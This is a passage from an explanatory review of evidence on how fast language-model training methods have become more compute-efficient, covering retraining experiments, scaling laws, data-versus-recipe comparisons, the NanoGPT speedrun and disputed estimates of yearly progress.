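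Most of the estimates also omit the compute used in post-training. Scher thinks this was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for the great majority of his models, though xAI used a lot of post-training compute for Grok 4. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, counting only pretraining makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. Ho says there is too little public data to estimate a trend in post-training.

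### Whether progress has sped up

Most of these estimates imply faster progress than the eight-month halving time for 2012 to 2023. However, the newer figures also include gains from post-training and often distillation, so the difference does not show that algorithmic progress accelerated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for an acceleration in the ability of the best models. They found that the yearly increase nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. Larger training runs, as well as better methods, could have contributed to this. The test also falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, when they ran it on simulated data that had none. Even a real change in 2024 would be a single break, which could reflect the arrival of reasoning models, whereas a double exponential requires the rate to keep rising.

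### A best guess of tenfold a year

Anson Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given ability, including post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that different methods all pointed to rapid progress. He also cited a direct comparison in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge exam, despite being trained with the same amount of compute. That comparison suggests that the compute needed falls 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

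Later papers still rely on the same estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses the figure of sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

Ho doubts his figure when he applies it to a longer period. Almost six years passed between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The total would be much smaller if progress sped up recently, which Ho considers possible. For example, four years at threefold a year and two at tenfold would make methods 8,100 times as efficient.

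A more recent model, nanochat, allows a rough check. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat, a small open-source model that matches it, cost $73 seven years later. By the essay's estimate, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, which leaves about 100-fold for everything else, or less than twofold a year. Savings tend to look smaller for easy targets like GPT-2, but 100-fold is still far less than a million-fold.

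Ho thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data and a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs, but he wrote that he was "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up".

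## Experiments that retrain old and new architectures

Statistics on published models rarely show which inventions saved compute, because developers change many things at once. An experimenter can instead put one old part back into a modern model and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well. Gundlach and colleagues did this to find the sources of the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small models, they could account for a saving of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

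### Removing one improvement at a time

The first set of experiments used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss predicts poorly, typically giving the right token a 1 in 200 chance, but 5.3 was the lowest loss that every version reached.

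| Change from old to new | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer (SGD to AdamW) | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word positions (sinusoidal to rotary) | 1.44 |
| Activation function (GeLU to SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Normalization method (layer normalization to RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

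None of these changes doubled efficiency on its own. To test them together, Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with a "retro" one that used the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times.

They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

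Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, removing one modern component makes it look more valuable than it was when researchers introduced it. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many models, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

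In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues worked in the other direction, adding improvements to a basic model. They used two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2.

| Addition | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
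| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. For the first three techniques, that product is 3.65 in the small model and 1.92 in the larger one, and the measured gains were 3.48 and 1.80. This fits the car analogy, since adding parts to an old design does not require fitting an old part into a new design.

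Sanderson and colleagues wanted to separate "compute-independent" advances, which help at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They put normalization and rotary encoding in the first group. The second includes the transformer, sparse attention (in which each token is linked to only some of the earlier ones), and multi-query attention (which mainly makes inference more efficient).

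The results fit this division only loosely. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank in the larger model, and the compute-dependent techniques stopped hurting performance but did not improve it. Both models were trained for 50,000 steps, but a full run of the larger one takes about 600,000, so some of the difference could come from stopping early. The two models are also too close in size to show much about a trend with scale.

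### Training old and new architectures at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues tested scale dependence over a wider range. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers, both modern and retro, with 1.6 million to 29 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text. For each type, they subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute:

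L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers therefore improve with compute at almost the same rate, so the gain from the changes researchers made between them hardly depends on scale. Switching the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute increases. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

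The general rule follows from setting the two losses equal. If the old method has coefficient A₁ and exponent a, and the new one has A₂ and b, they reach the same loss when

A₁ × C_old^(−a) = A₂ × C_new^(−b)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C_new gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_old/C_new = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a) × C_new^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C_new is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of compute, with no upper limit in the formula. With the fitted exponents for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the gain grows as the new model's compute to the power 0.39, or equivalently as the old model's compute to the power 0.28.

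### Measured progress without a new invention

An efficiency gain that grows with compute can be mistaken for a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use the same methods and differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Each is a mixture of experts, which splits part of the network into many subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. They assume that this design makes a transformer twice as efficient as an ordinary "dense" one at every scale.

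Suppose a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.35. If compute grows 4.1-fold each year, the advantage is multiplied by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64, each year. Gundlach and colleagues give the advantage's yearly growth as 63 percent. The table starts from an advantage of 100, chosen for illustration.

| Year | Training compute, relative to year 0 | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
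|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 164 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 440 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,159 | 1,181 | 2 |

Algorithmic efficiency grows faster than Moore's law when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against dense transformers. Both figures are correct, and neither involves any discovery after year 0. The gain over LSTMs is real in the sense that an LSTM would need ever more additional compute to keep up, but a developer who kept training models of the year 0 size would see no improvement.

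The statistical estimates can't show this effect, because their formulas assume the same saving at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose benchmark study found a sixfold saving a year, acknowledge that better methods might instead change how much a model's ability rises with compute, and leave that possibility for future work.

### The balance between model size and data

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. A developer with a fixed compute budget (C) has to choose between a larger model (N) and more text (D). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, gave the first influential advice, which was to increase N in proportion to C^0.73 and D in proportion to C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

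In 2022, the DeepMind researchers behind the scaling law used earlier found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for ten times the compute. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did better than their earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher, using the same compute but four times as much text. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists another measurement, in which the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.524, also close to an equal split.

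Much of the original error arose because Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. These parameters form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and they make up most of a tiny model but little of a large one. Across the models listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the total parameter count grows 174-fold, from 5.2 million to 902 million, while Kaplan's count grows about 2,500-fold, from 0.33 million to 826 million. Leaving out the table therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers, with parameters counted both ways, and also attributes a major part of the discrepancy to this choice.

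To calculate the gain from the correction, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that DeepMind's law was true and computed the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice. They then calculated the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best division between model size and data. By their formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by about 1 percent at 10¹⁹ FLOP, by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, and by a factor of about 7 at 10²³.

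The mistake therefore wasted little compute in small experiments, and the waste became large only as developers built much larger models. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, and they did not always document whether they did. But Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.44, which is close to what Kaplan recommended and far below the roughly 20 that DeepMind recommended.

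### Reconstructing the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves along the historical growth in the training compute of notable models, which reached about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, and then combined the gains.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
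| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent of the doublings. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes a twofold gain for mixture of experts, assumed from the literature, and the other small gains, scaled down because their combined effect was smaller than the product of their individual effects.

The total amounts to 2.1-fold progress a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, small advances they did not test, or errors in their own exponents.

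Progress looks much slower at a fixed small scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold in all, less than the 32-fold growth expected over ten years under Moore's law. By this account, algorithmic progress has been faster than Moore's law for the companies with the largest budgets but not for someone training a very small model.

Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a fifth to a quarter of total progress. Their formula gave it the same advantage at every scale, so if the advantage grew with compute, their estimate of the yearly trend would have included that growth.

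### Steady progress or jumps

The reconstruction fails the test of whether progress came from many separate advances, because a single invention supplied 72 percent of the doublings. In Moore's 1975 breakdown of chip progress, each of three sources supplied between roughly a quarter and two-fifths. Even if the missing factor of 6.5 came entirely from other advances, the transformer and the corrected balance would still account for about seven-tenths of the doublings in the 22,000-fold total.

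Progress in the reconstruction is also uneven over time. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20- to 50-fold from published translation results. With the corrected balance, the advantage reached about 1,300-fold in 2023. Counted in doublings, three-fifths of that gain came with the transformer itself, and the rest accumulated at about 60 percent a year as training runs grew. The average of 2.1-fold a year combines the initial jump with the slower growth after it.

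The growth after 2017 looks steady because spending on compute rose steadily, so it isn't evidence that researchers discover improvements at a constant rate.

People inside AI companies describe a more regular flow of advances. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Small advances can be common and still contribute little, since even if their gains multiplied fully, it would take 24 improvements of 1.2-fold to match one of 77-fold. The essay estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance, better learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

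Gains were similarly concentrated in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), where an AI agent improved the accuracy of an image-recognition network by 27 percentage points and the first change it accepted provided about four-fifths of that. The comparison is weak because this change added a feedforward sublayer, a standard component of transformers, to a design that lacked one.

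A trend that depends on compute also comes close to failing the condition that it should not merely result from growth in another input. But methods might still have improved if compute had not grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. With fixed compute budgets, they might have looked for methods that save more compute in small runs. The experiments measure how much the methods that researchers did invent help at different scales, so they don't show what researchers would have invented with fixed budgets.

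### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude in compute. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls this extrapolating "heroically" and points out that the strength of scale dependence might vary with scale.

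Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the exponents into a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, those totals equal 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold a year, still faster than Moore's law. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the resulting curves no longer matched the experiments. An earlier abstract, on the paper's ICML conference page, gave 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the current total. The two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain in every version of the calculation, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

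Kaplan and colleagues derived the wrong exponent from models that were too small, which is a reason for caution here. Gundlach and colleagues also used small models, in which the embedding table holds most of the parameters. Their largest LSTM has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, so the table accounts for about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. They measured compute directly, so they avoided Kaplan's counting error, but an LSTM in which the table holds only a small share of the parameters could scale differently.

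The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the transformer's, found that one layer worked better than two, and left out dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, because it made results worse. Better settings at the larger sizes could still narrow the gap. Similarly, a study found that with the right settings, plain SGD came close to the Adam optimizer, which researchers had long thought transformers needed.

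On the other hand, the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage in normal use. The models read passages of only 128 tokens, and one of the transformer's main strengths is using information from much earlier in a long text.

The transformer's exponent is better supported. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093, which is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reports with the same tokenizer. DeepMind found a higher exponent, 0.154, with different data and a different tokenizer. No experiment varied the training data, so these results can't show whether better data also saves more at larger scales.

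### Later evidence on scale dependence

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between LSTMs and transformers at the scale of recent language models. Droppo and Elibol, in an earlier study of speech cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also found that transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs. But several other studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer had almost no effect on the exponent.

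In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence that architecture can change the scaling exponent. They began training a transformer with fewer layers, then copied its middle layers partway through to make it deeper. Compared with a standard transformer, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

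They also tested their extrapolation, which Gundlach and colleagues lacked the resources to do on a comparable scale. They trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters using eight times as much compute as the largest run in their fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. The fitted curves give a gain of 1.8 at that size and a projected gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

This scale dependence is much weaker. Ten times as much compute raises the gain by about 9 percent, whereas it would more than double a gain that grows as compute to the power 0.35. Improvements that change the exponent may therefore be more common than Gundlach and colleagues found, but most may change it too little to produce a fast trend.

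When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified architectures with the settings that worked best for the standard transformer, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Unsuitable settings could also have made the LSTM's exponent look worse than it is.

Mixture of experts may be another scale-dependent improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage over a dense transformer grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain. One estimates sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* argues for a gain of three- to sixfold, because many comparisons train both designs on the same amount of text, even though a mixture of experts needs more text per active parameter to perform best.

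If the gain from mixture of experts does grow with compute, the earlier example would show some progress when measured against a dense transformer, and zero progress only when measured against an earlier mixture of experts with the same design. A sevenfold gain at 2023 compute, instead of the assumed twofold gain, would also close about two-thirds of the remaining gap to 22,000, measured in doublings.

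Scale dependence explains less of the most recent progress. Ho noted in February 2026 that AI systems had become more capable over the previous year even though training compute had not grown much. Gains that appear only when training runs get larger can't explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

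## Experiments on data and training recipes

None of the experiments with old and new architectures varied the training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better text had mattered more than better algorithms. He objects to the usual division of AI progress into compute and algorithms because he thinks forecasters credit algorithms with much of the progress that came from data.

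Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the benchmarks. He writes that Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody tests for this.

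Millidge gave no measurements and called his evidence "theoretically just vibes". He proposed training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes, using each recipe on both 2022 and 2025 text with the same compute, to see where the gains came from. He expected most of the gains to come from the text.

### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a larger version of this experiment and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text collection. Each recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger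 and has more sophisticated filtering.

All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. Patel and Han trained them with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance of model size and data at each budget. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss depends on the training text and so could not be used for the comparison. They expressed the results as compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 versions.

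| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 39 months |
| New text | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Both, measured together | 15 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 8 | 1.41 | 24 months |

At this scale, recipes alone improved more slowly than Moore's law. The margin of error on their yearly factor is 1.19 to 1.29, compared with 1.41 for Moore's law. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty to be larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. Training text improved slightly faster than Moore's law. Data contributed 3.6 doublings and recipes 1.9, or about two-thirds and one-third of the total gain. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes because they divide one multiplier by the other.

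### Why the two gains do not multiply

Patel and Han measured the joint gain directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text, and found a factor of 15. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 for the new text and 3.7 for the new recipe, gives 44, about three times as much. The two figures would match only if each improvement saved the same proportion of compute with or without the other. Crediting the new text with its full factor of 12 leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the new recipe, while crediting the new recipe with its full 3.7 leaves a factor of about 4 for the new text.

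This seems to conflict with their finding that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A statistical model that gives each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

Both findings can be true, because gains in score can add up even when reductions in compute do not multiply. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 2 points to the score with the old text and 4 points with the new text, and that a new recipe adds 1.1 points with either. Gaining those 1.1 points through compute alone would take 3.5 times as much compute with the old text but only 1.9 times as much with the new text, because extra compute raises the score faster there. The grid is also noisy, since Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination.

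The joint gain is a better measure of overall progress because developers adopt new recipes and new text together. It is only a little faster than Moore's law and far below the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

### What could differ in larger models

The largest of these runs used about a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model. Patel and Han think their experiment undervalues recipes, because much of the research on models has made large training runs possible. In a large network, the gradients used in training can grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing, and developers have changed the order and type of the layers to prevent this. Small models rarely have this problem, so these changes save them little compute. Patel and Han also left out new tokenizers, and their measure does not capture techniques that make inference cheaper.

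The gain from better data might shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large one can absorb more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text. A developer with a large compute budget would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

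The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which are in ordinary English prose and use little of what a model learns from patents or code. The collections might have ranked differently on a programming test. Progress in data therefore comes partly from matching the text to the test, as Millidge had argued.

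### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since May 2024, to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. All entrants use the same text, which isolates the effect of training recipes from that of data. The starting code took 45 minutes. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a May 2026 entry that took 81.2 seconds, 33 times faster. It beat the previous record by 0.6 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments.

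Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on LSTMs and transformers, analyzed the contest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026), using AI models to estimate how many operations each record-setting run performed. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Other software improvements, such as keeping the chips busier, made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest, although the starting code was already well optimized in that respect.

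Gundlach estimates progress at 1.61-fold a year, measured in FLOP. He treats the starting code as equivalent to the methods of 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over seven years. Progress within the contest was much faster, but at first entrants were mostly catching up with published research. The research organization METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold.

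Entrants depended more on new ideas after January 2025, and progress slowed to about twofold a year. METR's July 2026 note on the speedrun reports that training time fell 57 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, and that no single record contributed more than 8 percent. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement took very roughly 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. That figure stayed about the same while training speed doubled.

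Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from many separate advances, a pattern that the reconstruction of 2012 to 2023 did not show. It was still uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months.

Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks may not work in larger models. Entrants can tune every setting for one model size and one target, which may explain why they progressed faster than the published recipes that Patel and Han tested. But developers later used the contest's most successful invention, an optimizer called Muon, in large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. Gundlach also found that the speedrun's techniques together gave similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains in the small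 one.

His 1.61 is almost the same as the 1.58 he interpolates from the earlier retraining experiments for training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. He calls the match "suspiciously close", and it is partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers, which the speedrun does not. Over 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain.

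### From $43,000 to $73

All these sources of progress, together with cheaper hardware, have lowered the cost of matching GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the starting code for the speedrun and later built nanochat, the small model mentioned earlier. According to his *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, at $8 an hour per processor. Karpathy beat its average score on 22 benchmarks in about three hours on eight H100 chips, which rent for about $24 an hour together. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years.

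In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down. The yearly factors and shares below follow from his numbers.

| Source | Factor | Yearly factor | Share, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 | 25% |
| System tuning | 2.5 | 1.14 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | 33% |
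| All together | 600 | 2.49 | 100% |

None of the four sources of improvement alone matched the pace of Moore's law. System tuning runs the same calculations more efficiently on the chips, so it does not count as a saving in training compute. Learning algorithms and data together give a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured.

The agreement is encouraging but weak, because Byrnes offered his split only as a plausible illustration. His hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 30 percent a year, and he did not measure the other three. Gundlach gets a hardware factor of 11 from 2019 to 2024 alone, but he uses the H100 speed that Nvidia quotes for calculations that can skip zeros. The peak speed for ordinary training at the same precision is half that, which lowers the factor to about 5.5, near Byrnes's figure.

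In March 2026, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy switched to a text collection from Nvidia called ClimbMix, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. He had already tried several other collections, and each had made the results worse. An automated research program then found improvements on a model half as deep, and these carried over to the full-depth model well enough to cut the time to 1.80 hours. At the same rental price, that is about $43, a thousandth of the cost in 2019.

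### The dispute over fourfold progress a year

Progress may be much faster inside AI companies. In January 2025, Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He started from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year, which is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time expressed as an annual rate. He thought progress had probably sped up since, and noted that the 2020 estimate left out hardware and efficiency.

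Byrnes does not believe the figure of four. He takes it to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over the roughly seven years Amodei had worked on transformers, and he cannot find enough improvements to explain that. He estimates that better learning algorithms contributed less than a factor of 10. Better data and methods for handling long texts contributed more, but he doubts they account for the rest. That leaves system tuning, which he thinks cannot keep compounding.

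Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, can never exceed 100 percent, so a developer at 40 percent can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it. Developers can also speed up the arithmetic by storing numbers less precisely, but each number needs at least one bit. Byrnes accepts that tuning might speed up careless early code 20-fold, and might still bring a 3-fold speedup many months later, but he rejects the idea that it could bring a 10-fold speedup every two years indefinitely.

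He also suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore utilization to 60 percent, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at full value would be wrong to multiply by 1.5 as well.

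A commenter on the essay gave figures that support the ceiling. Utilization was 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 percent for PaLM in 2022, and about 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025, on many more chips. Estimates of total system gains still vary widely. METR cites two calculations of how much faster or cheaper training GPT-2 has become since 2019, excluding hardware improvements. Whitfill's is 707-fold and Gundlach's is about 75-fold. Both include FLOP savings of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in all, which implies that everything else contributed about 20-fold in Whitfill's estimate and 2-fold in Gundlach's.

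The same commenter thought Byrnes had undervalued learning algorithms. The retraining study tested about six innovations, but DeepSeek, Kimi and others have published dozens more. The commenter credited Muon alone with a factor of about 2. A co-author replied that the study covered only the period up to 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms to 10-fold in the revised essay.

Other commenters questioned Byrnes's reading of Amodei, who had guessed at the current rate but had not said that it had held for seven years. Byrnes reworded the passage but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when more of the easy improvements were still available. One commenter replied that far more researchers now work on the problem. Another had always assumed that Amodei's figure included better data.

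Amodei's fourfold annual rate may include hardware improvements. He measures the gains in dollars, says that new hardware has the same effect, and later in the essay calls the fourfold rate a decrease in cost. If the rate does include hardware, and hardware improves 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, about threefold remains for everything else. That is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold, but still about twice the rate that Patel and Han measured in small models. Only the companies have the records that could show which rate is right.

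### How much of the progress is data progress

Gundlach's analysis made him more doubtful of Millidge's claim. Karpathy had matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, using fewer than 30 billion tokens from a collection called FineWeb-Edu. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion. FineWeb-Edu therefore looks three to four times as efficient as GPT-2's training data, and about ten times as efficient when the comparison is with the smallest GPT-2. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy trained his model on each text only once. OpenAI could have saved much of that compute with a larger collection of the same quality.

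Gundlach sums this up as "it is not the data, but how you use it". He guesses that better data quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, contributed a factor of 2 to 4. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

His point about repetition applies less to Patel and Han. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even their largest models could have trained on OpenWebText without repeating it much. Their 12-fold gain must therefore come mainly from what the texts contain. But if the new recipe accounts for its full 3.7-fold gain, the data contributes only about a factor of four to the joint gain. That is at the top of Gundlach's range, so the two sides disagree less than their headline results suggest.

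Another comparison shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of better data from those of better methods. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 but matched their HellaSwag scores. A commenter took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the others had, which could explain the difference just as well.

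In some cases, improvements in data can't be separated from improvements in algorithms. Developers use language models to filter text and write new training material, so a better algorithm can produce better data. Practice problems for reinforcement learning and the methods for training on them are useless without each other. In such cases, a single percentage for data's share of progress would mean little.

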